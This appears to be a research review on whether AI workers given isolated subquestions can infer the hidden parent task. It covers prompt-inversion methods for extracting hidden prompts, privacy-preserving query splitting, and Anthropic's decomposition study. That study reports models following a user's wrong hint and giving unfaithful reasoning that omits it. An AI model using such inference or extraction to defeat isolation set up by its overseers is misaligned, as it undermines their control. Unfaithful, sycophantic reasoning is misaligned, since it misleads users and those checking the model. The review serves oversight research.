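In an automated scheme, a language model would usually read the whole task and write the subquestions. The worker would see the subquestions, which are the model's output, but not the parent task, which is part of its prompt. Language model inversion means trying to recover a hidden prompt from a model's output. Researchers study it mainly because companies want to keep their chatbots' instructions secret, but the research also gives some idea of how much a subquestion could reveal about its parent task.

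### Recovery from next-word probabilities

A model calculates next-token probabilities from the whole prompt, so they may contain traces of words far back in it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Model Inversion* with 100 Wikipedia texts. They replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. The probabilities still differed when the replaced word was far back, and much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

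The team then trained T5-base, a small language model, as an inverter, which takes the probabilities as input and writes out the prompt. They gave 2.33 million prompts from public datasets to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and, for each prompt, recorded the next-token probability of all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They tested the inverter on prompts that they had held back from training.

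The inverter recovered 27 per cent of prompts word for word from the base model and 23 per cent from the chat model. Its token F1 scores were 78 and 76 out of 100, respectively. Token F1 combines the share of the inverter's output tokens that were in the real prompt with the share of the real prompt's tokens that it recovered.

A worker never sees these probabilities. Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on text alone, with one output per prompt. It recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 was 65, so it got many of the words right.

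Names were hard to recover even from probabilities. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck must have won the Nobel Prize in 1937, given that *Of Mice and Men* came out that year. The inverter returned the same kind of question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. A question about sit-and-go poker tournaments became one about Texas hold'em. These would be bad mistakes for someone trying to steal a prompt, but knowing the kind of request might be enough for a worker to infer the purpose of a task.

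The scores also depend on how closely the prompts resemble those used in training. Exact recovery from the chat model fell from 23 per cent to 8 per cent on a set of coding requests and 7 per cent on a set of chatbot conversations, both unlike most of the training prompts. The training prompts include standard formats, such as a question followed by "OPTIONS" and a list, which an inverter can learn to fill in.

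### Recovery from 64 answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained an inverter to work out a prompt from ordinary text alone. They gave it 64 answers to each prompt together, generated with a setting that makes the answers vary. The answers from Llama 2 Chat were at most 64 tokens long. The inverter recovered 21 per cent of prompts exactly from the chat model and 41 per cent from the base model, with token F1 scores of 80 and 84 respectively. It needed 30,000 training prompts, while the earlier method needed more than 2 million.

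Several answers are more useful than one because each may mention something that the others leave out, but all of them may omit part of the prompt. One of the paper's examples asks which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is a nonrenewable resource. All three printed answers give coal and explain why, and none mentions solar or wind energy. A reader could guess the question from a single answer, but not the other two options.

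Going beyond 64 answers hardly helped. With 256, the BLEU score, which measures overlap in short phrases, rose only from 56.8 to 57.7.

The inverter also worked to some extent on models it had not been trained on. It recovered 9 per cent of prompts exactly from GPT-3.5's answers, 7 per cent from Mistral 7B's and 6 per cent from Gemma 2B's. It did worse with unfamiliar prompts than with unfamiliar models. On real users' ChatGPT prompts, exact recovery was close to zero and token F1 fell to 30.

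Zhang and colleagues put more weight on cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts as an embedding model represents them. It was 84 out of 100 even on the real users' prompts. That may be only a little better than a poor guess would score, because in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5's guesses shared few words with the real prompts (a token F1 of 19) but still scored 78 on the same measure. When asked whether the real and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs, GPT-4o answered yes for 44 per cent of them.

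No method can recover a part of the prompt that does not affect the output. Zhang and colleagues describe a chatbot instructed to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a technology forecaster. If the user never types the word, the answers show only the historian role. Much of a parent task is hidden in the same way, because a subquestion about one step need not depend on the other steps.

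### Later methods and single outputs

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) went back to using probabilities but recorded them at many steps of the answer, because a model may not use some parts of the prompt until later. The share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat rose from 24 per cent with one step to 41 per cent with 16 and 51 per cent with 64. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, at 33 per cent with 32 steps, which they suspect is due to its more extensive chat training.

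Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tried to recover users' prompts from a single text output of up to 256 tokens. This is closer to a worker's position. They trained a small network to convert the output into a form that the original model could turn back into the prompt. This requires access to the original model's weights. Their method recovered 10 per cent of prompts exactly, compared with 4 per cent for the method of Zhang and colleagues under the same conditions.

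GPT-4o, which had no special training for this and saw only four examples of outputs with their prompts, also recovered 4 per cent.

| Experiment with Llama 2 Chat (7B) | What the inverter receives | Exact recovery | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One text output | 0% | 65 |
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23% | 76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text outputs | 21% | 80 |
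| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at 64 steps | 51% | 89 |
| Ye and colleagues | One text output | 10% | 66 |
| Ye and colleagues, using GPT-4o | One text output and four examples | 4% | 52 |

The first four rows use prompts from Morris and colleagues' collection, and the last two use eight other datasets, so the two groups are not directly comparable. The GPT-4o result is probably the best guide to what an ordinary worker could do, since nobody would normally train a worker to recover prompts. However, GPT-4o is an older model, and current models may do better.

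In many schemes, the worker would be a copy of the model that wrote the subquestion. An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that this gives the worker only a small advantage. When they replaced the original model with a different one, Qwen2, in the step that writes out the prompt, exact recovery fell from 6.7 to 6.6 per cent.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a small model to predict text backwards. It reads an answer from the last token to the first, then continues into the prompt that came before. *PTP* reports an exact-match score of 65 and a token F1 of 64 on 100 test prompts. These scores can't both have their usual meanings, because a perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100, so if 65 per cent of the prompts were perfect, the average would be at least 65. On cosine similarity, the method scored 86, while a version of Zhang and colleagues' method trained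 on more real data scored 89. These results make it hard to say whether the backwards method is an advance.

The paper's examples are more informative than its scores. The team sampled seven possible prompts for one answer about finding out competitors' prices. One matched the real prompt exactly. The others included a request for a list of pricing strategies and a question about attracting clients, but all seven mentioned pricing strategies. In another case, the user had asked how to exploit an effect in options markets and for a simple trading strategy "with code". The recovered prompt included the effect and the trading, but not the request for code.

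### Stating a task from examples

A scheme might try to hide a subtask's instruction by giving the worker only examples. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tests whether a model can state the missing instruction. The model receives several inputs with their correct outputs and must write one instruction that would produce every output from its input. The prompt presents this as a puzzle, and the researchers checked that people found it clear.

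In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, by contrast, a model only had to continue the pattern and may not have been able to describe it.

However, the instruction is usually different from the purpose. From "98.6 → 37.0" and "101.3 → 38.5", a worker could infer the instruction to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, but an ordinary fragment would have included that instruction anyway. Unusual rules can reveal more about the purpose. If the examples are customer emails and the output is "urgent" only when the customer mentions a lawyer, the rule suggests that a company is trying to spot possible lawsuits.

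### Why a subquestion is harder to invert than an answer

None of these inversion experiments used subquestions. The most obvious difference is length. A 20-word subquestion has fewer than 30 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' inverter could read up to 4,096 tokens of answers to one prompt. Ye and colleagues used only one output, but it could be many times as long as a subquestion.

An attacker can also send a chatbot more questions. Zhang and colleagues recovered the hidden instructions of custom chatbots partly by asking each chatbot to describe itself and suggest uses. An isolated worker can't question the model that wrote its fragment.

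The outputs in these experiments also differ from subquestions in content. They were usually answers to the whole prompt, and answers often repeat the question. For example, the answer about competitors' prices began by telling the user to reach out to competitors, in almost the same words as the prompt. A model writing a subquestion has to select one part of the task and can leave out the rest.

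Ye and colleagues point out that "1+1" and "3-1" both produce "2", so nobody can tell from the answer which prompt was used. Likewise, by Bayes' rule, if a model would write the same subquestion equally often for a thousand different tasks, the worker who receives it learns almost nothing about which of those tasks it belongs to.

But a model that has read the whole task may not write such a neutral question. It may copy words from its prompt, and these shared words help an inverter. The network that Ye and colleagues trained increased the attention given to words in both the prompt and the output, from 1.46 to 1.70 times the average for the text. The question may also include details the worker doesn't need, or a constraint that makes sense only given the parent task.

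In a direct test, one model would split many different tasks into subquestions, and a second model would try to match single subquestions to their parent tasks. Researchers could then compare the second model's accuracy with guessing, both for subquestions written normally and for those written to reveal as little as possible.

### One subquestion in two wordings

Suppose the parent task is to decide whether to pause a trial of a new malaria vaccine in children. One step is to work out a percentage, and the model splitting the task might write:

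"Nine of the 214 children had a fever of 39 °C or higher within 48 hours of the second dose. What percentage is that, to one decimal place? Say if it is above 5 per cent."

It could also write:

"What is 9 as a percentage of 214, to one decimal place?"

The percentage is 4.2 in both cases. In the first version, "children" and "second dose" suggest a vaccine, and the 48-hour period suggests that someone is monitoring side effects. The unexplained 5 per cent limit suggests that a decision depends on the result. The worker couldn't tell that the vaccine was for malaria, but it could reasonably guess that it was helping with a safety check.

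The second version could come from the same trial, a staff survey or a child's homework. The two numbers in it would matter only if the worker had seen them elsewhere.

Removing only the medical words would not have been enough, because "What is 9 as a percentage of 214? Say if it is above 5 per cent" still reveals that somebody cares about a threshold. The program that combines the answers can make that comparison, so the worker's prompt can leave out the limit.

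This works because the step is pure arithmetic. If the worker instead has to say which childhood vaccines often cause a fever after the second dose, no rewording can hide that the task involves vaccines.

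## Split requests: keeping a user's purpose from whoever handles one piece

Several research groups have built systems that let someone get help with a task without telling the helper what the task is for. They mostly wanted to protect privacy from a prying worker or company, rather than from a model with aims of its own. But they measured how much the pieces reveal and how much worse the answers get, so their results are directly relevant to whether isolation can hide a purpose.

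### Pictures cut into squares

The earliest of these systems used human workers. Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay strangers a few cents for small jobs like typing out a handwritten form, which may be a medical record. Celis, Reddy and Singh (2016), in *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, observe that a whole job may reveal private information even when none of its pieces does on its own. They measure leakage as a function of who gets which pieces, because two harmless pieces may be revealing if they go to the same person.

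*Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing* (Kajino, Baba and Kashima, 2014) tested splitting on 500 photographs of people doing one of ten things, such as fishing, cooking or playing the guitar. Workers were asked to mark the people's heads, while the activity was meant to stay hidden from them. Each photograph was at most 500 pixels on each side, and a worker saw only a square clipped from it, between 50 and 300 pixels wide. Neighbouring squares overlapped by half, so a head cut by one square would usually be whole in another.

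To find out what one worker could recover, the team showed squares containing heads to 50 workers each and asked them to pick the activity from the ten options. They defined leakage as the mutual information between the square and the guess, which measures in bits how much the guess depends on the square. It is zero if workers guess the same way whatever they see, and at most 3.3 bits with ten options. Wrong guesses count too, because a worker who draws a false conclusion about someone can still do harm. The team measured quality by how far the answers from clipped squares differed from those from whole photographs.

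Making the squares wider than 100 pixels hardly improved the marking of heads, but leakage kept rising all the way to 300. A 100-pixel square covers only 4 per cent of a full-size photograph, so the workers could do the job well while seeing very little. (One careless worker spoiled some of the results at 200 pixels, which is a reminder that a piece seen by few people depends heavily on each of them.)

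Kajino and colleagues explain that splitting works when a small piece is enough to do the task but not enough to reveal the secret. A small square of a picture can show a head, but recognising that someone is fishing usually takes more of the picture. They expect the same to hold for transcribing a meeting from clips of a few words, though they did not test it. Temperatures can also be converted piece by piece, but deciding whether to pause a vaccine trial takes evidence from the whole trial.

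### Workers who pass on what they see

This method assumes that workers don't share their squares. If a requester picks workers at random, the risk for any one picture is small. If 10 of 1,000 workers secretly share their squares and each picture goes to four people, Kajino and colleagues' formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,900 that two or more of the four are among those 10. Over 500 pictures, the chance of this happening at least once is about 23 per cent.

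Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), tested whether crowd workers would pass on what they saw. They posted a job on Mechanical Turk that asked workers to type out the text in an image, and a second job, under a different name, that paid five cents to anyone who did the first one and reported back. When workers only had to click "done", 74 per cent of those who did the first job came back. When they had to copy out the details of an obviously fake credit card, 62 per cent did. When the card looked real, 33 per cent did.

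The real-looking card put off more than half of the people who would otherwise have come back, but a third of the workers handed over what seemed to be a stranger's card number for five cents.

A bigger worry for schemes that split tasks is that a group can combine pieces that are harmless on their own, which Lasecki and colleagues call reconstruction. In their example, a US postcode, a sex and a date of birth each reveal little about a person, but together they uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. Cutting a task into smaller pieces protects it from individuals but not from an organised group, and Lasecki and colleagues warn that it can also spoil tasks that need the whole context. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitive task assignments in crowdsourcing markets with colluding workers*, try to reduce the risk by using workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to be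 colluding.

Copies of a language model that have no memory can't combine what they've seen like this, but the company that runs them can. The language-model systems below therefore generally assume an adversary that sees everything the user sends. An isolated worker with one piece would usually learn less, so the leakage figures for these systems are closer to an upper limit for such a worker, at least if it is as capable as the assumed adversary.

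### A trusted model that writes the request

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models. A small one on the user's machine reads the request and writes a new prompt that leaves out private details. A stronger remote model answers this prompt. The small model then combines the answer with the original request, which never leaves the machine.

The team tested the system on 237 real requests to ChatGPT, each containing about three personal details, such as names and employers. Leakage was the average share of these details that another language model, acting as judge, found in the outgoing prompt. Quality was the share of final answers that the judge rated at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer. The best version used Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one.

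| What the remote model received | Leakage | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | 100% | 88.2% |
| The request with the details blanked out | 0% | 77.2% |
| PAPILLON's new prompt | 7.5% | 85.5% |
| Nothing (the local model answered alone) | 0% | 81.5% |

Blanking out the details lowered quality so much that the user would have done better not to ask the remote model at all. PAPILLON beat the local model by only four points, a gap that could be chance with 237 requests. The judge's verdicts on quality were also rough, since people agreed with them only 65 to 71 per cent of the time. They agreed with its leakage scores 86 per cent of the time.

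The leakage score counts personal details, but a prompt without any can still make its purpose obvious. One user wanted help with an email applying for a processor job in Noida at Wipro, an Indian technology company. PAPILLON's prompt left out the company and the city, but it asked for a formal email to a human resources department about an opening for a processor in operations, so any reader could tell that the user was applying for a job.

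Most systems of this kind measure leakage in a similar way. *P2Skill* (2026) gives the model that splits requests a longer list of things to look for, including relationships, health, money, legal matters and facts that the request only implies. But everything on the list is a fact about a real person, and a company's plan to close a factory might contain no such fact and pass the check. Sensitive material is also hard to find automatically because, as Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Preserving Privacy in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2015), a reader often needs a lot of context to recognise it.

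### Generic subquestions

*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring purpose. In one example, a researcher is looking into a new treatment for a particular cancer. A single question about an unusual compound could reveal to a remote provider what the whole project is about, even though the question names nobody.

Their system, GTKA, splits the question into generic subquestions on the user's machine and sends these to remote models. A local model then uses the answers to write a final one. To make the subquestions less revealing, the team trained two models against each other. The first writes several sets of subquestions for each question. The second, the attacker, sees a whole set and tries to write out the original question. Each set then gets a score:

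score = α × quality − β × leakage

Quality is the similarity between the final answer and a reference answer, and leakage is the similarity between the attacker's reconstruction and the real question. The weights α and β reflect how much the user cares about each. The first model learns to prefer sets with high scores, the attacker trains on the new subquestions, and the cycle repeats.

The team tested this on biomedical questions averaging only 14 words and scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. A small local model scored 16.1 on its own, GTKA scored 21.4, and a remote model that saw the full question scored 25.0. The attack succeeded on the first guess for 18.4 per cent of the questions and within three guesses for 36.1 per cent.

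The older methods used for comparison, which filter or disguise the question, allowed between 19.3 and 21.5 per cent on the first guess, so GTKA improved on the best of them by less than one percentage point. With a second pair of models, it again did better than these methods by less than a point. The abstract describes this as a significant reduction in leakage, which seems overstated. The gain in answer quality over those methods is more convincing.

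### Real questions among decoys

*ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) mixes the user's real question, undisguised, with false ones. A local model splits the request into subquestions. A second writes decoys for each by replacing the private details, so a decoy for "What are the responsibilities of software engineers?" might be a question about school teachers. The user sends all the versions to the remote model, discards the answers to the decoys, and has a third local model combine the rest.

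Splitting a request reduces the number of decoys needed. Suppose that a request contains *m* private details and the user wants to hide each one among *k* alternatives. An attacker may already know some of the details, so an unsplit request needs a version for every combination, or *k*^*m* versions. If each subquestion contains only one detail, *k* × *m* versions are enough. With three details and 15 alternatives, that is 45 versions instead of 3,375. The reduction was smaller in the experiments, where splitting cut the cost by a factor of 3.3 on average with 10 alternatives and 18.2 with 50.

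The privacy measure has three requirements. A false detail must differ enough in meaning from the real one, the real one must make up no more than a fixed share of the versions, and every decoy must read fluently. Mai and colleagues trained two fairly small models to pick out the real prompt, and when the decoys were fluent, the models did little better than guessing. In a second test, on inferring users' gender from tweets, accuracy stopped falling once there were about 15 alternatives.

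The team acknowledges that a stronger attacker might do much better. The real subquestions come from one request, so they may fit together in a way that the decoys don't. If the real subquestions are about airline mergers and landing rights, while the decoys are about dentistry and shoes, a capable model could look for the combination that makes sense. A worker with only one question couldn't do this, or tell whether its question was real.

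The decoys also copy the structure of the real question. Someone who sees questions about the responsibilities of engineers, teachers and nurses can tell that the user wants a job description, though not which job the user cares about. Every decoy reveals the user's purpose when that purpose is in the part of the sentence that stays the same.

### Measuring the purpose directly

*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of leaked purpose. Its main example is a health authority that must divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The authority's local model replaces the hospitals' names, stocks and needs with placeholders, then asks a remote model how to distribute the supplies to minimize harm from shortages. The request contains no private detail, but a reader could still guess that a public-health emergency is under way.

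The researchers distinguish the context of a task (here, hospitals and medical supplies) from its operation (sharing out a limited stock according to priority). Their system, PriCon, disguises either or both:

- To hide the context, the local model reduces the task to an abstract problem about groups, resources and limits. It then gives this problem a new story, in which a data centre shares out computer chips among jobs that train AI models.
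- To hide the operation as well, it first changes the mathematics. The allocation becomes a search for the cheapest path through a set of graphs, which also gets a new story.

The remote model returns a method for solving the disguised problem. The local model keeps a private record of what each element stands for and uses that record to apply the method to the real task. If the local model can't proceed, it sends a follow-up question in terms of the disguise, because describing the actual difficulty could reveal the task.

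The team tested 100 tasks, with a remote model as the adversary. The model read the whole exchange and guessed what the user was doing. When the user had only removed sensitive values, its first guess was right for 93 to 99 per cent of tasks. With two decoy-based methods newer than ConfusionPrompt, it was right for 3 to 30 per cent. With PriCon, it was almost never right, and the team reports that the remote model's help remained useful.

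The result for removed values matters most for the question about workers, because it shows that a language model can infer nearly everything about a request's purpose even when the request contains no names or numbers. But these requests were complete, and a fragment would often contain less of the context or the operation.

PriCon's near-perfect score needs more caution. Even no correct guesses in 100 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. More importantly, the disguise would work less well on a reader that knew the chips were a cover story, because it could ignore them and consider which real problems have the same structure. It might not guess that the real problem involved hospitals, but it could recognise that something was in short supply.

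The method also requires a task whose solution doesn't depend on its subject. A rule for sharing out chips works for bandages too, but advice on which patients can safely wait for treatment depends on medicine, so a remote model can't give it without knowing that the question is about patients.

### What hiding the context costs

Context helps a worker give a better answer, but it may also reveal the user's purpose. The next table shows how much answer quality three of the systems lose by withholding or disguising that context. The last column shows how much of the remote model's advantage over a local model the user keeps, as a share.

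| System | Local model alone | With protection | Full request sent | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | 81.5 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 60% |
| GTKA | 16.1 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 59% |
| ConfusionPrompt | 32 | 54 | 56 | 92% |

The scores measure different things, so only the last column is even roughly comparable. For ConfusionPrompt, the scores are percentages of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, with GPT-4o as the remote model. The share kept depends on the dataset, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was about 73 per cent.

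ConfusionPrompt keeps more of the advantage because the remote model still gets the real wording, and adding decoys doesn't change the answer to a real subquestion. The user has to send extra queries, though, and accuracy still fell from 79 to 73 per cent on StrategyQA with GPT-4o. That loss must come from splitting the question and recombining the answers, so splitting can reduce accuracy even when every worker sees a clear question.

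PAPILLON sometimes withheld so much context that its prompts were too vague to get a useful answer. When one user wanted an email rewritten, it instead asked the remote model about cheap ways to travel. Randomly replacing words with similar ones may reveal little, but it harms the answers even more. In *Semantic Encryption* (2025), a model solved none of the school-level maths problems in a standard benchmark after a method called SANTEXT had altered the wording.

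How much quality a requester loses by reducing leakage depends on the task. The workers who marked heads needed almost none of the picture that gave away the activity, so the requester could hide the activity with little loss of quality. For the researcher with the cancer question, the unusual compound is both the most revealing part of the request and the part a useful answer has to address.

### Computing on encrypted data

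Homomorphic encryption hides a request without changing its wording. The user encrypts the request, the server runs the model's calculations on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the result. The server's owner never sees readable text, so it can't infer a purpose from the content, however much context the request contains. But encrypted data takes up much more memory, and, as *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the server has to replace some of the model's functions with polynomial approximations, which add work and can reduce accuracy. Yao and colleagues call the amount of computation prohibitive and note that providers would have to change their services. The method is better suited to simpler calculations, such as the document search in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), where the server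 multiplies a table of numbers by an encrypted query. Even with faster computers, the model would still perform essentially the same calculation as it would on readable text, so if that calculation includes inferring the purpose and adjusting the answer to it, the encrypted version does too.

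## Isolated subquestions: what removing the surrounding context changes

Isolating a subquestion removes part of the request, whereas encryption leaves the whole request in the model's input. Removing that context can change the model's answer even if the model could correctly guess what is missing.

Researchers at Anthropic measured this effect in 2023 while working on a different problem. The step-by-step reasoning that models often wrote before answering (a chain of thought) was not always faithful, meaning that it could leave out something that had affected the answer. If a user hinted at a wrong answer, a model might argue for it without mentioning the hint. This was a problem for people who hoped to check a model by reading its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* tests whether answering subquestions separately makes the reasoning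 more faithful.

### Three ways to answer one question

One of the paper's examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The researchers compared three methods:

- With chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then picks an answer.
- With decomposition in one context, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed and answers them in the same text, with the original question still in its input.
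- With factored decomposition, the model writes similar subquestions, but a fresh copy of the model answers each one. The copy that has to date The Shins gets general instructions and worked examples, but nothing about Paramore, the answer options or the user.

Some subquestions depend on the answers to others, so factored decomposition runs in rounds. The model first sends out the subquestions that can stand alone, then fills their answers into the remaining ones and sends those out. When it has enough information, it uses the full list of subquestions and answers to choose an option for the original question.

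The model tested was a chat version of the base behind Claude 1.3. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets: HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), StrategyQA (questions whose steps the model has to work out), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong because of misconceptions).

Isolation made the answers less accurate. Factored decomposition scored 81.8 per cent, compared with 85.6 for decomposition in one context and 86.0 for chain of thought. On the science questions, it scored 85.7 per cent, below the 88.0 the model got by answering directly after seeing some examples. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. When a copy of the model couldn't answer, the model sometimes repeated the subquestion instead of adding the missing information.

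### A wrong hint from the user

The researchers then biased each question by adding a sentence in which the user said they thought a particular wrong option was correct but were curious to hear the model's view. The last column below shows the original accuracy minus the fall in accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy without hint | Fall with wrong hint (points) | Accuracy with wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
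| Direct answer after examples | 79.7% | 16.6 | 63.1% |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 64.7% |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 56.5% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 | 72.6% |

Both kinds of decomposition split the question, but only one handles each piece in a fresh context. Splitting the question within a single context made the model rely more on the hint than ordinary chain of thought did, so the improvement seems to come from the fresh contexts rather than the splitting.

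Isolating the subquestions (factored decomposition) lost about 4 points on ordinary questions and gained about 16 on questions with a wrong hint, compared with decomposition in one context. On these figures, factored decomposition would beat chain of thought only if more than about a third of questions came with a wrong hint. Questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA had only two options, so the hint always named the only wrong answer, and the researchers think this probably skewed the results on those datasets.

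A second planted bias showed no clear difference between the three reasoning methods. The researchers arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "A", then counted only new questions whose correct answer was not "A". Accuracy fell by 7.1 points when the model answered directly, by 1.2 with chain of thought and by 2.8 with decomposition in one context. With factored decomposition, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, probably by chance.

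### How the hint still got through

The wrong hint still lowered factored decomposition's accuracy by 9 points. The hint could affect the copies' answers only if a subquestion carried some trace of it. But the model that wrote the subquestions had the hint in its input, and presumably so did the model that made the final choice. Removing the hint from one of these stages at a time would show which contributes more to the drop.

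The final choice also depended on more than the copies' answers, as a model that already knows which band is older can ignore a wrong date. In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed in 10 per cent of cases with chain of thought, 29 per cent with decomposition in one context and 34 per cent with factored decomposition, yet the researchers judged that over two thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed it.

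One experiment in the appendix is closer to author inference. Users stated a view on philosophy, politics or language technology while introducing themselves, then asked a related question. To consistently give the answer a user would like, the model had to infer it from the introduction. A model unaffected by the introduction should disagree with the user about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7 per cent of cases with chain of thought and 14.7 per cent with factored decomposition.

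The researchers do not count this as a success for factored decomposition. They think the model probably just failed to write subquestions that conveyed the user's views. But in a scheme that isolates workers, leaving out those views is the goal, because a copy can't adapt its answer to views it has no evidence about. The final answers still agreed with the user 85 per cent of the time, perhaps because the input included the introduction again when the model combined the answers to the subquestions.

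These figures describe one chat model from 2023, which learned from 14 worked examples how to split questions. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which could change both the effect of a hint and how much accuracy is lost when subquestions are isolated.

### People who saw a few hundred characters

Ought had already tried something similar with people. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to decide what a music critic thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole review propose different answers, one honest and one meant to mislead the judge. The judge can ask up to six questions, and each goes to a new judge, who also has to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one.

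Ought said it had not yet shown that this worked reliably. The games also grew very large. One ran for more than two months and involved 22 people and 195 assignments without settling the original question.

In a later, simpler experiment, Ought (2020) had an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and make a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with the quotes for and against it. The claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

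Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had subclaims, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. But Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracy between 55 and 67 per cent.

Some mistakes came directly from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers. The rest of the review showed that they were in their twenties, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quote. Ought describes such cases as ones where a claim is more than 60 per cent likely given the quote, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review. The judge had no way to get the missing information, which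 amounts to nearly four bits.

Some steps need much less context than others. In a 2018 experiment described in *solving math problems by relay*, players each spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed it to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled that writing a fast test for prime numbers didn't require understanding the full problem. Finding a bug, however, often required understanding both the problem and the code.

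### Whether the judges guessed the larger task

Ought's account of the film-review experiment does not include what judges guessed about the rest of the argument. Ought asked judges whether they had already seen other parts of the argument, and excluded their judgments if they had. Ought also published the judges' written explanation of each judgment, so a researcher could search these for guesses about the film or the main claim.

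These experiments were not designed to keep participants ignorant of the purpose of the work. Ought's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wrote that participants in its early, small experiments knew the research background. In the music-review game, many participants developed strategies that suited only that game and that kind of review, so they evidently knew what sort of task they were working on. The reading limit restricted their evidence about a particular review, but they still knew roughly what the work was for.

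The experiments are therefore better evidence of how missing context hurts workers' performance than of what workers can infer. Poor performance also matters for secrecy, because people tend to fix a failed step by restoring some of the context they withheld. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), also at Ought, list restoring context as one way to improve language-model programs that split up a task.

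### Books that the model already knows

A model may also know context that nobody supplied. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to summarise whole books, most of them novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model, further trained on human summaries and preferences, summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until one was left. It also received as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit, so the passages were not fully isolated.

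GPT-3 still lacked context at times. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". The novel was almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, but that did not prevent the mistake and may even have contributed to it, since the novel is famous for its proposals.

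In other cases, the model used facts that the passage did not contain. One summary relied on Leia being Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars*. The summary of a new *Hunger Games* prequel mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. An isolated worker can therefore bring in outside context that is wrong for its task.

To check for prior knowledge, the team replaced many of the characters' names in a Harry Potter book. The altered text still contained "you-know-who", the phrase characters use to avoid saying the villain's name. The model changed this phrase to "Voldemort", although the team had renamed him. Like "hook turn" in the Reddit comment, the phrase was enough for the model to recover a fact that the text did not state. The team does not report how often this happened.

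The researchers also had a set of questions about books and film scripts, which they meant to answer from the model's summaries. When they gave the largest GPT-3 model the questions and a few examples, with no summaries or book text, it matched or beat the best earlier systems on every measure but one, where it came very close. The question writers had worked from Wikipedia's plot summaries, which GPT-3 had probably seen in training. A short question was often enough for it to draw on what it knew about the story.

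For their main test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for their text to be in GPT-3's training data. The model could still have a lot of information about their subjects, since the list included the *Hunger Games* prequel and a memoir by Barack Obama.

In a separate test on an existing collection, the team could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the books. They inspected the intermediate summaries and concluded that the model had mostly followed the text it received. A model can therefore recognise a book and still base most of its summary on the passage.

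### Influence and knowledge

A worker with no memory can base its answer only on its fragment, what it learned in training, and chance. Write *B* for some fact about the whole task, *F* for the fragment and *A* for the worker's answer. If *B* can affect *A* only through *F*, then:

I(*A*; *B*) ≤ I(*F*; *B*)

Here I is mutual information, which Kajino and colleagues used to measure leakage from clipped photographs. The inequality means that neither the answer nor a worker's guess about a fact of the task can depend on that fact more than the fragment does.

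For the user's hint, this limit can be close to zero. The researchers had added the hint as an extra sentence, and a subquestion about when The Shins formed would probably be the same without it. Removing the hint from the copy's input therefore removes its influence and leaves the copy with nothing to infer it from.

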